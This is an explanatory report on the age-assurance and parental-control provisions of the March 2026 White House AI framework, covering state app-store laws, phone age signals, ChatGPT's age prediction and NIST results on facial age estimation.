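# Age assurance and parental controls in the March 2026 White House AI framework

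## What the White House proposed for children

The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence is a four-page set of recommendations to the US Congress for new federal law, published by the White House on 20 March 2026. In the first of its seven sections, which concerns children, the White House asks Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, give parents more control over what their children do online, and require safety features against sexual exploitation and self-harm. Later sections deal with electricity prices, copyright, free speech, innovation and job training. The last covers state AI laws, many of which the White House wants Congress to override.

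Duball reported in *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations* that President Donald Trump had put two advisers in charge of the work: David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Fox News, they first spent several weeks talking to lawmakers, including the majority leadership of both chambers. Sacks left his role soon afterward, and by early April Mitchell, White House correspondent for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, called him the "former AI czar".

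The framework has no legal force, because only Congress can pass the laws it recommends. In *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the law firm Holland & Knight, Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out that it creates no new legal obligations and directs no agency to write rules. AI companies therefore came under no new federal duty to ask users' ages when it was released. Earlier AI documents from the same White House, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, mostly assigned work to federal agencies, but this one leaves all of it to Congress.

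### The executive order behind it

The White House produced the framework in response to an instruction in Executive Order 14365, which Trump issued on 11 December 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that fifty sets of state AI rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He wanted "a minimally burdensome national standard" instead.

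The legal term for this is preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. The power rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or a court can find that a statute does so implicitly. When a statute is explicit, how much state law it displaces can depend on a few words. For example, the federal law on workplace benefits sets aside state laws that "relate to" pension plans, according to Thomson Reuters' legal glossary, so a company with staff in twenty states can run one plan under one federal law.

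A president cannot preempt state law by announcing a policy, and Congress had already declined to preempt state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws from a large budget bill (Route Fifty, *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step*, 2026). In his December order, Trump therefore told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a recommendation for a federal statute that would preempt them.

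The order mentions children twice. It states that the national framework should "ensure that children are protected", and it bars the two advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety.

### The seven points

The children's section of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with a general statement that AI services "must take measures to protect children" while parents keep control of their children's digital lives. Seven bullet points follow, ordered roughly from what Congress should provide or require, to what it should affirm, to what it should avoid.

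In its first point, the White House mostly praises what the Trump administration has already done and asks Congress to "build on" it, without specifying how. That work is chiefly the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes.

The second recommendation is that Congress give parents and guardians "robust tools" to manage privacy settings, screen time, the content their children see, and account controls. It does not specify who would have to build the tools, which could be the AI company, the phone maker or the app store.

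The third and fourth points would put duties on companies, and both apply to AI platforms and services "likely to be accessed by minors". Under the third, Congress should establish "commercially reasonable" and "privacy protective" requirements for age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The White House gives one example, "parental attestation", meaning a parent's statement of the child's age. The fourth point is the only one of the seven with "require" as its main verb. Services would have to include "features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm to minors". The White House leaves Congress to decide which features to require and how much they must reduce those risks.

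The fifth point asks Congress to affirm that "existing child privacy protections apply to AI systems", and specifically mentions limits on collecting children's data to train models or target advertising. Affirming the current statute, which protects children under 13, would not extend it, so this point alone would not fill any gap in the law.

The last two points are that Congress should avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability", because either could lead to excessive litigation, and that it should avoid preempting the states' "own generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. A generally applicable law covers conduct whatever technology a person uses. Child-safety groups noticed that this wording is narrower than the December order, in which Trump had shielded state *AI*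 laws on child safety.

The White House's public announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), had a different emphasis. Its paragraph on children begins with the idea that parents are best placed to manage their children's upbringing, then covers account controls and features to guard against exploitation and self-harm. It does not mention age assurance.

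### What counts as age assurance

Age assurance includes age estimation and age verification. Age estimation is a judgement of someone's probable age without proof of identity. A cashier does this by appearance when selling wine to a grey-haired customer, and software does it using a selfie, a voice or a record of someone's online behaviour. Age verification relies on a trustworthy record, such as the driving licence a cashier uses to work out the age of a customer who looks nineteen.

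The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), uses the same two categories and adds a third, age inference, in which a verified fact implies an age. For example, a person who can authorise payments on a credit card is presumably old enough to hold one. The cashier looked at the second customer and then checked a document, which the standard calls successive validation.

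Parental attestation, typically a parent entering a birthday when setting up a child's first tablet, fits none of these. The standard expressly excludes decisions based on parental controls, parental consent or a parent's testimony, partly because the documents involved vary so much between countries. The White House therefore uses "age assurance" more broadly than the standard does, and the one method it names is outside the standard's scope. A legislator who wanted to write parental attestation into law could not take a test of its quality from the standard, though this does not show that a parent's word is worthless.

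The standard covers a user's own statement of age, such as ticking a box marked "I am over 18", but a system that relies on this alone counts as ineffective for controlling access to age-restricted content or services.

### What the section leaves out

The framework contains no definition of "minor". Child-safety advocates who spoke to The Daily Signal wanted Congress to supply one, so that the protections would reach everyone under 18. The age matters because the existing federal law on children's privacy stops at 13. A fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot every night might fall inside all of the new protections or none of them, depending on the number that Congress picks. (The word "chatbot" does not appear in the framework either.)

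The White House does not assign any agency to enforce these proposals. In the section on innovation, it asks Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards". This implies that an existing agency would enforce the age checks. The Federal Trade Commission, which already enforces the children's privacy law, is the obvious candidate, though the White House does not name it.

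The framework also includes no penalties for services that skip the age check, and it does not address whether parents could sue them. Its only guidance on liability is a warning against too much of it. It sets no compliance deadline for companies, though Kratsios gave Fox News a target for Congress: "This year. As fast as we can."

Parental attestation is the only method the White House gives as an example. It neither endorses nor rules out face scans, identity documents or age signals (the age ranges that a phone's operating system or an app store can pass to an app). A law requiring a passport scan and a law accepting a birthday typed by a parent could both arguably fit the White House's wording, although "privacy protective" would count against the passport scan.

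A short list of recommendations normally leaves some details to the people who draft the law, and Crossan and colleagues read the framework as deliberately leaving enforcement and institutional design to Congress. They also describe the children's section as the most detailed part of the document. Still, the section omits most of what would determine whether the age-check requirement is strict or nominal, so people who want opposite laws could both support the framework.

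### Kratsios's explanation

Kratsios explained the children's section in an interview with The Daily Signal, which had obtained a draft. He described two kinds of provision. The first, "at the most base level", was "an age assurance process for app stores, for example", so that parents could make sure the apps their children use are approved for minors. The second, which he called "potentially even more important", was account controls over privacy, screen time and content. He also wanted Congress to set specific, unambiguous standards so that parents would get these controls.

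Kratsios's example does not quite match the text. The third point puts age assurance on "AI platforms and services", and the framework never mentions app stores. An app store could establish a child's age once and pass the result to every app on the phone. Under the framework's literal wording, each AI service would have to check the child's age itself, including services that a child reaches through a web browser. Kratsios may only have been using a familiar example, and it is hard to tell from the interview which design he preferred.

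Kratsios told The Daily Signal that the focus on children was one of the provisions that "will make it all work and come together", because protecting children had support in both parties. A few days later, he told a conference that "we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it", which included child safety, as Nextgov reported in *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026). *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that protecting children had not been a core part of the administration's AI strategy before. It suggests that putting children first may acknowledge how important the issue had become to both parties, or may be an attempt to soften preemption by leading with proposals that few people oppose. Kratsios's remarks are consistent with both explanations.

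An early sign that the bargain could attract votes came from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had voted in 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. At the same conference, he said that a framework that set a federal standard, instead of only blocking state laws, was "a very different thing". He was encouraged that, as he read it, the framework left state child-safety laws in place, though that reading later proved contentious.

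But combining children's online safety with preemption could also cause both to fail. Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Nextgov/FCW that a package of children's online safety bills would be harder to pass with a moratorium inside it. An unnamed industry source said both parties wanted AI safety for children, at least at a high level, but there was no such consensus on blanket preemption. If they are right, Kratsios had the effect backwards, and including preemption would reduce support for the children's safety measures.

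*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June the White House was offering senators a package that would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for federal online-safety laws and age verification. Kratsios's deadline now looks out of reach. Efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

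## Which services must check ages, and what a parent's statement can prove

The White House's age-assurance proposal is one sentence long, and most of what companies would have to do depends on a few phrases it leaves undefined. "Likely to be accessed by minors" determines which services the duty covers. "Commercially reasonable" and "privacy protective" limit the checks Congress could require. The proposal's one example, parental attestation, already exists in a basic form on iPhones and Android phones, so its strengths and weaknesses are fairly easy to see.

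### Services likely to be accessed by minors

The phrase comes from children's design codes, which are rules on how online services should treat young users. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, to write a code for services "likely to be accessed by children". The Commissioner took "likely" to mean more probable than not. The code therefore covers services meant for adults if children use them in practice, but not services where a child's access is merely possible. California's legislature borrowed the wording for its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which a federal court blocked before it took effect. Both the UK code and the California act define a child as anyone under 18.

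The California act is the more useful of the two on evidence because it lists what a regulator may consider. The list includes reliable audience figures showing that a significant number of children routinely use the service, advertising aimed at children, and design elements that appeal to them, such as cartoons, games or celebrities. It also includes close similarity to another service that children use and the company's internal research on its audience. A minimum age in the terms of service is not on the list, presumably because the test concerns who actually uses the service.

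Congress could adopt this list, write its own or leave the phrase undefined. Duball read the wording as a sign that the administration is open to a "knowledge standard", a rule on what a company must know about its users' ages before a duty applies. Lawmakers have argued over that standard for years in other children's bills. "Likely to be accessed" is a demanding version of it, since a company could have the duty without knowing that any of its users are children. Biometric Update, in *Age assurance a baseline requirement for AI in new White House framework*, expects the phrase to cover chatbots, generative AI tools and other consumer-facing AI systems. The publication serves the identity-check industry, which would gain from a broad reading, but the wording does support one.

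A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT would clearly qualify, because children use it for homework and the company's own data would almost certainly show this. A companion app, in which a chatbot acts as a friend or partner, would probably qualify too, even if its terms allow only adults. Under California's list, celebrity personas and cartoon characters are evidence, as is resemblance to a rival app that many teenagers use.

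Coding assistants are harder to classify. A company that sells one only to other businesses, through accounts that employers set up, has a good argument that minors are unlikely to use it. That argument is much weaker if the product also has a free version that is popular in school computing clubs.

An AI tutor that schools buy for their pupils clearly has minors among its users, but an age check adds little because the school already knows their ages. Parental attestation is also poorly suited to accounts that the school creates.

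A shop's customer-service bot may be the hardest case. Anyone can open it, including a twelve-year-old tracking a parcel. A regulator could plausibly show that many children use a toy shop's bot, but probably not a plumbing wholesaler's. It is also unclear whether the duty would fall on the shop or on the company whose model runs the bot, because "AI platforms and services" could describe either.

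Companies would have to decide whether minors were likely users before checking anyone's age. Age signals from phones could provide evidence, since a developer whose app requests an age range from every phone could soon work out what share of its users are under 18. But Google bars developers from using its signal for advertising or analytics, as Android Authority reported in *Google Play's got a new system for letting apps deliver age-appropriate experiences* (2026), so a developer might have the data but be unsure whether it may use them to calculate that share.

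California has since passed a chatbot law that avoids the problem. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators that choose the second option do not need to know who their users are.

### "Commercially reasonable" and "privacy protective"

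"Commercially reasonable" is an old phrase in American commercial law. A lender that repossesses a car, for example, must sell it in a commercially reasonable way, and a court reviewing the sale can compare it with what dealers normally do. If Congress used the phrase for age checks without defining it, each company would choose a method and a judge might later decide whether it was good enough, probably by looking at cost and common industry practice.

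States already use this kind of language in app store laws, where similar wording covers methods as different as checking a passport and accepting a parent's word. *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart* (Hales, 2026), a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the laws of Utah, Texas and Louisiana. Texas requires "commercially reasonable methods of verification". Google, which has to comply with the Texas law, gives government identity documents, credit cards and facial age estimation as examples. Utah and Louisiana require "commercially available methods" that are "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", and both allow a parent to vouch for a minor's age.

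Hales also points out that neither Utah nor Louisiana defines "accuracy" or authorises an agency to explain it. Utah's original text, Utah Code (2025), offered more certainty because an app store could instead use a method that complied with a state agency's rules. The legislature dropped that option in 2026.

A federal law with the same gap would leave companies to guess how many errors are acceptable, whether a small developer may do less than a large one, and when to check a user's age again. The White House's warning against ambiguous standards covers only rules on what content is allowed, but a vague rule on age checks could lead to litigation just as easily.

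"Privacy protective" has no settled legal meaning, so a company could argue that any method less intrusive than a passport scan qualifies. Congress could write limits into a federal statute similar to those in Utah Code's *App Store Provider and Developer Requirements*. Under the Utah law, an app store may collect only the data it needs to verify age, obtain a parent's consent and keep compliance records. The store must encrypt age data in transit and may share it only with developers or as the law requires. Developers may use the age range only for age restrictions, safety features and legal compliance.

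### From a parent's statement to an app's settings

Biometric Update takes the White House's mention of parental attestation as a reference to Apple's system, in which a parent approves an age range and the phone passes it to apps. Google has built a similar system for Android.

Suppose a mother sets up an iPhone for her eleven-year-old. In the family settings on her own phone, she creates a child account and enters the child's name and birth date. Apple may ask her to confirm that she is an adult. Its instructions tell her to "be sure to enter the correct birthday" but include no step for proving the child's age. On Android, she would supervise the child's account and manage the age in Family Link, Google's app for parents.

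Apple keeps the birth date with the child's account, and apps never receive it. According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, an app requesting the user's age range sends its age boundaries to the device, which returns the user's range. An Apple code sample separates users aged 13–14, 15–17 and 18 or over. Google's default ranges are 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18 or over, and Google's *Understand age signals responses* explains that developers can replace these with up to three minimum ages of their own.

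When the eleven-year-old opens a chatbot app that asks for an age range, the mother's settings determine whether the app receives one. On an iPhone, she can choose to share the range always, never, or only after a prompt. On Android, sharing is off by default, and one switch in Family Link controls it for every app that uses the system, according to *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* by Feng (2026), a vice president at Google Play. The system began in Brazil, and Google planned to extend it to all users worldwide by the end of 2026. If a parent or an adult user declines to share, the app receives no age range, so it cannot tell whether the user is an adult or a child.

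The app receives an age range and a label showing where the age came from. Apple's labels distinguish an age that the user entered from one that a parent entered, according to PPC Land. iOS 26.5 added a third label, "confirmed", for ages set with a stronger method such as a credit card or identity document, according to the age-check company k-ID. Google has four tiers. The first covers information from the user that Google "may or may not have confirmed", and the second covers ages that a parent manages. The two higher tiers, for ages checked with documents, cards or selfies, appear only where the law requires verification, such as in Texas. Elsewhere, an adult who has proved her age to Google with a digital identity document gets the same label as someone who typed a birthday.

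The last step is for the app to change its defaults. A chatbot could switch off romantic role-play for anyone under 18, or start a child's account with stricter content filters. Neither phone company requires a particular change, so a chatbot could still treat an eleven-year-old as an adult even if the child's mother did everything right. Feng told developers that they keep "complete agency" over their features and settings, and Apple's *Declared Age Range* makes developers solely responsible for complying with the law.

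Utah's law will close part of this gap. When an app first applies any safety defaults its developer has created, the developer must use the lowest age range indicated by the app store or its own data. If the store reports an adult but the developer's records show a fourteen-year-old, the defaults for the fourteen-year-old apply until a parent changes them. The law does not require developers to create safety defaults.

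### Where the chain breaks

An honest parent can give a child's exact birthday, while software can only guess it from a face. But an app cannot tell whether an honest parent made the statement. Lauro Fava, a technology-law specialist quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US child safety measures set out in new AI policy framework*, called attestation by another person "notoriously difficult to implement effectively in digital services". He said a platform must first work out that a user is a child and so needs a parent's statement. It then has to identify the person making the statement and confirm that they are the child's parent or guardian.

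The simplest way for a child to get around the system is to set up the phone alone. In the United States, Apple requires a parent to create the account for a child under 13. A teenager outside a family group controls their own age-range setting, and the signal identifies a child who enters an early enough birth year as an adult. In *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025), Apple announced that child-appropriate defaults would stay on while a parent postponed the full set-up, and that parents would be able to correct a wrong age later. These changes reduce the problem for families who pay attention, but do little for a fourteen-year-old whose parents never look at the phone.

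Shared devices cause a different error, because Apple's signal describes the person logged in to the device. If a father hands his daughter an iPad signed in to his account, a chatbot app on it will receive the father's age range. Utah will let developers ask the store again when they reasonably suspect that someone of a different age is using an account, but they would have to notice that from the user's behaviour.

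The most important gap for AI is probably the web. The signals go to apps, and Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* lists only Android phones, foldables and tablets as supported devices. Many chatbots also run in an ordinary browser, and a child who opens one on a laptop bypasses the app store. In June, Apple (2026) announced a partial remedy called Ask to Browse, a setting that lets parents require a child to ask permission before visiting a new website in Safari. This can keep a child off a chatbot's website, but once the parent approves the site, the chatbot still does not receive the visitor's age.

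Parents can also give the wrong age, either by mistake or because their child wants an app that is closed to twelve-year-olds. Checking a child's birth date against a government identity document would be difficult because many American children don't have one, as Apple pointed out in 2025. Even in Texas, where the law requires verification, Google labels a supervised child's age as managed by a parent.

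Finally, the adult making the statement may not be the parent. According to Apple's *If you're asked to confirm that you're an adult*, a person can confirm adulthood through existing account information, a credit card or a scan of an identity document. An older brother or a stranger with a credit card could pass. To prove parenthood, a family might have to produce a birth certificate or a custody order, which would be hard to describe as privacy protective. Attestation is attractive mainly because it requires people to reveal so little, and making it reliable would remove much of that advantage.

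The "guardian" label shows only that someone managing a family account entered a particular birth date. k-ID, which runs age checks for games, treats this as unverified, just as it does an age the user entered. The company has a commercial interest in further checks, but its judgement seems right wherever a service needs proof. A parent's word may be enough if the purpose is only to set sensible defaults for families who want them. Fava worries more broadly that some children have no parent able or willing to take part, and that a rule based on parents' statements would protect those children least.

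### State laws on app stores and operating systems

Several states have chosen to put the first age check on the app store or the phone's operating system. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed app-store laws in 2025, and Alabama followed in 2026. The three 2025 laws require an app store to establish whether each new user is an adult or a minor, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app. These laws apply the same rules to every kind of app, including chatbots and calculators.

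Utah's duties begin on 6 May 2027, a year later than the legislature first planned. App stores will get a further 12 months for people who already have accounts. Under the amended statute, a store's methods for minors "shall include affirmative age attestation by a parent", combined with other details from the account. Hales reads this as permission to rely on a parent's statement, though it could also mean that every minor's check must include one. Either way, Utah has written the White House's preferred method into law and also requires other information, though Hales notes that the effect of that requirement is unclear.

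The Texas law is already in operation. Google began sending age signals for eligible Texas accounts created after 28 May 2026, and Apple applied new rules to accounts created from 4 June. Under Apple's rules, adults in Texas must confirm their age to use certain features, and users under 18 must belong to a family group. A child must ask permission for every download, and parents cannot switch this requirement off. Apps are always supposed to receive the user's age range, but in *Age assurance in Texas*, a developer wrote to Apple that some Texas users in its tests could still decline to share it.

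Texas also goes further than Utah by requiring app stores to verify that the adult has legal authority to make decisions for the child. Hales expects this to make it harder for minors to use apps at all. An appeals court allowed Texas to enforce the law during a legal challenge, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place in July 2026 (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). By August, the appeals court was considering the challenge itself (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*).

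California's AB 1043 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*. It requires the operating system's supplier to have the device ask the account holder, at set-up, for the user's age or birth date. If the user is a minor, the account holder is meant to be a parent. Apps then receive one of four age ranges. The law does not require anyone to check the answer, so it is the closest of the three to pure parental attestation.

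California lawmakers considered a wider version in 2026 but removed the expansion from a follow-up bill, AB 1856, according to Alajaji's *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (2026). Alajaji writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes such laws. The narrower bill passed the legislature in late August, with a final vote of 69 to 0 (LegiScan, *California AB1856*, 2026).

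### Who should do the checking

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been the most vocal supporter of checks at the app store. Kaspersky's *Do Apple's new child safety initiatives do the job?* quotes Meta as saying that parents "want to have the final say over the apps their teens use". Meta supports laws that would make app stores verify a child's age and get a parent's approval before each download. The practical case is reasonable, since a parent could state an age once instead of to dozens of apps. Fava, who was not arguing for Meta's plan, observed that parents struggle with many separate control systems.

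Critics reply that Meta wants someone else to bear the legal risk. Biometric Update quotes Mark Kluepfel, a business owner who argued on LinkedIn that Meta would get "a legal shield" if app stores checked ages. By his figures, Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and had more than 86 lobbyists across 45 states. Under the federal children's privacy law, a general-audience platform can face fines if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13 without a parent's consent. Kluepfel thinks Meta hopes to avoid this risk by moving verification to Apple and Google.

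He is probably only half right that app-store age checks would shield Meta. If an app store tells Instagram that a user is eleven, Instagram knows the user is a child, and ignoring the signal becomes harder to defend. Meta would benefit more if the store wrongly identified a child as an adult, because it could then blame the store or the parent. A central check isn't a bad idea for that reason, but it matters whether a law lets a service rely on the store's answer when the service's own data suggest a different age. Utah's rule on using the lowest age indicated is one sensible way to limit that reliance.

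Apple objected in its 2025 paper that age checks at the app store would make every user hand over sensitive information, although only a fraction of apps need to verify age. It compared the App Store to a shopping mall, where a shop that sells alcohol checks its customers' ages but nobody has to give the mall a date of birth to reach the food court. Apple also warned that people who would not or could not provide documents might move to the unrestricted web. Apple has its own interest in opposing checks at the store, since they would put legal duties and costs on its business.

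The mall comparison is strongest against document checks for everyone, as in Texas. It is much weaker against a system in which a parent enters a birth date once, like the one Apple itself built. It also weakens as developers add chatbots to ordinary apps, because more developers then have a reason to check ages.

Web access is probably the best reason to leave the final duty to establish age with AI services, as the White House's text does. A chatbot company could accept the phone's age signal in its app, but it would need another method on its website.

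## Estimating or verifying age from faces, behaviour and documents

A chatbot company that doesn't receive a user's age from their phone, or doesn't trust it, has to work out the age itself or pay another company to do it. OpenAI does both, estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour and sending adults who dispute the estimate to Persona, an identity-check firm that can scan a face or a document. Other companies offer credentials that let a person prove their age once and reuse the result elsewhere.

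### Prediction from account behaviour

OpenAI announced on 20 January 2026 that it was rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), lists the signals it uses as the age the user stated, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how they use the account over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the person talks about. When OpenAI is not confident, or has incomplete information, it gives the account the teen version.

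The account stays open, but the teen version limits sensitive content such as romantic role-play and shows no advertising. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can verify their age through Persona, after which OpenAI stops predicting it. Users don't have to provide anything new for the prediction, because OpenAI bases it on records it already holds.

The appeals process corrects only one kind of error. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify, and has a reason to act on them, but a fifteen-year-old wrongly placed in the adult version gets no prompt and has a strong reason not to report the mistake. OpenAI's policy of choosing the teen version when in doubt should reduce the number of teenagers placed in the adult version, though the company gives up advertising revenue on every account it puts in the teen version.

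Neither document gives an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many teenagers the model misses. Even a fairly good model would misclassify many people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model correctly flagged 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 10% of adults. On a service with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, it would flag 90,000 of each. Half the people in the teen version would be adults, and 10,000 minors would still have the adult version.

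Evasion probably takes little skill. A teenager can borrow a parent's account, which already has a long history and conversations about adult matters such as tax returns. This is much easier than imitating an adult, which would require the teenager to know the signals and change when and how they use the chatbot for as long as they use it.

### Facial age estimation

For facial age estimation, the user takes a live selfie. Software finds the face in the image and passes it to a neural network trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The network returns an estimated age, such as 22.4, and the system compares it with a threshold. The service needs only the estimate or a yes-or-no answer, and the company running the check can then delete the photograph. This differs from face recognition, which compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person.

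The best public evidence on accuracy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and is updated as new entries arrive. For the edition of 28 August 2025, NIST ran 33 algorithms on about eleven million US government photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and interviews at immigration offices. The government had recorded each person's age, so NIST could check every estimate.

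The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and actual ages. On one set of Mexican visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 2.6 in 2025. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, the 2025 errors ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

Average error is a poor measure of how many minors pass as adults, because a low average can include a few large overestimates. In *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, Biometric Update reported that a new algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest average error of any entry for South Asian women, at 2.5 years, in NIST's February 2026 update. But the algorithm ranked 25th for ages 17 to 22 on false positives, meaning people wrongly passed as old enough.

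Age estimates are unreliable near the legal limit, so services usually set the threshold higher. Where the limit is 18, a common threshold is 25, and anyone whose estimated age is below that must prove their age another way. NIST calls this "Challenge 25", after the policy that shops use for alcohol.

With that seven-year margin, Regula's algorithm, one of the strongest entries, had a false positive rate of 2.4% for 17-year-olds in the August 2025 edition. Yoti, a British company that already supplies software to social media platforms, had a rate of 6.7%. Both did better with younger children, with Yoti's rate falling to 3.9% at 16 and 1.0% at 14. As of NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in the Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

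The margin burdens young adults because, at a threshold of 25, Regula's algorithm would send 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds to a second check.

#### How far the test results carry over

NIST's photographs are official portraits, mostly well lit and facing the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues found much higher error rates in webcam pictures from border crossings. Yoti's newest algorithm judged 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older in the immigration-office photographs, and 19.7% in the border pictures. For boys, the share rose from 0.8% to 7.7%.

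Yoti has argued the opposite, that NIST's images make its product look less accurate than it is. In 2024, the company said that it captures phone images at 720 by 800 pixels, cropped closely around the face, and that this was a key reason its own published error rates were lower. That explanation serves Yoti's interests, but it is plausible, since NIST's immigration-office images are only 300 pixels square. It applies less well to a teenager using an old laptop in poor light.

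Estimates also vary for the same face. Hanaoka and colleagues tested the algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina takes every day in the same pose. His estimated age changed by an average of one to three years from one photograph to the next. In a one-minute video of one of the NIST researchers, the estimates changed when he smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

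A teenager who can retry the scan is more likely to pass. If a 17-year-old had a 6.7% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give a 29% chance of passing at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because someone who looks young in one selfie usually looks young in the next. Limits on retries still matter, and a published error rate for single photographs does not include the effect of retries.

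NIST did not test disguises, make-up or attempts to fool the camera, such as holding up a photograph of an adult. Vendors sell separate "liveness" checks, which try to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. A low error rate in NIST's evaluation does not show how well these checks work.

### A service with a million users

A hypothetical chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 users who are minors, with 25,000 at each age from 14 to 17. (Younger children are left out because they would rarely pass.) The number of minors who pass is 25,000 multiplied by the sum of the false positive rates at the four ages. For Regula's algorithm at a threshold of 25, those rates are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2% and 2.4%, which add up to 4.1%, so 1,025 minors pass.

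Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the share of adults whom each algorithm would challenge if every age from 18 to 71 were equally common. At a threshold of 25, Regula's algorithm would challenge 12.6%, or 113,400 of the 900,000 adults. The table gives the same calculation at thresholds of 25 and 28 for Yoti and for the weakest entry in these tests, from the Chinese developer Hangzhuo AIlu.

| Algorithm | Threshold | Minors who pass as adults | Adults who face a second check |
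|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 25 | 1,025 | 113,400 |
| Regula | 28 | 250 | 171,000 |
| Yoti | 25 | 3,325 | 82,800 |
| Yoti | 28 | 925 | 136,800 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 25 | 38,700 | 43,200 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 28 | 17,800 | 96,300 |

NIST's tables have no figures for a threshold of exactly 18, but they can be used to calculate a lower bound. To keep false positives below 10%, Regula's algorithm needs a threshold of 20 for 15-year-olds, 21 for 16-year-olds and 22 for 17-year-olds. A threshold of 18 would therefore let through more than 10% of each group, or over 7,500 minors in total. The true number is probably far higher, because a 17-year-old would pass if the algorithm overestimated their age by one year.

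Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 therefore stops at least 6,475 minors and sends fewer than 18 more adults to a second check per minor stopped. Raising it from 25 to 28 stops another 775 minors and sends 57,600 more adults to a second check, or about 74 per minor. A legislator might reasonably want the first increase but not the second, at least for a homework chatbot.

More accurate software would do little to reduce the number of adults challenged, because almost all the challenges come from the margin between 18 and the threshold of 25. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 fall below 25, so even a perfect estimator would challenge 13% of adults, slightly more than Regula's algorithm does. The number would be higher on a service with a young audience. If a third of the adults were under 25, a perfect estimator would challenge 300,000 of them.

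The choice of vendor matters even more than the margin. At a threshold of 25, the weakest algorithm lets through almost 38 times as many minors as Regula's, while inconveniencing fewer than half as many adults. A statute that required only a "commercially reasonable" method, without an error limit, might allow either algorithm.

### Differences by sex and skin tone

Most algorithms overestimate girls' ages more than boys'. In the immigration-office photographs, Yoti's false positive rate for girls was seven times its rate for boys, and Regula's algorithm passed 1.2% of girls and 0.3% of boys. A few algorithms had the reverse pattern, including both from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology.

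Men are more likely than women to be wrongly flagged as underage. In the May 2026 update, an algorithm from the identity company Entrust wrongly flagged 12.8% of adult men and 6.0% of adult women, both among the lowest rates so far. Shufti, another identity-check vendor, reported that its algorithm passed 20.2% of underage girls as adults and wrongly flagged 15.7% of adult men. Shufti presented these as good results, and its figure for girls ranked sixth among the eleven algorithms with a comparable function. A check with error rates like these would protect boys noticeably better than girls.

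Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity, and left out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents. They did not measure skin tone. Lighting and camera settings make it hard to recover from a photograph, and the Fitzpatrick scale, which AI researchers often use for it, was designed to classify how easily skin burns in the sun. They also point out that an algorithm may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones or eyebrows.

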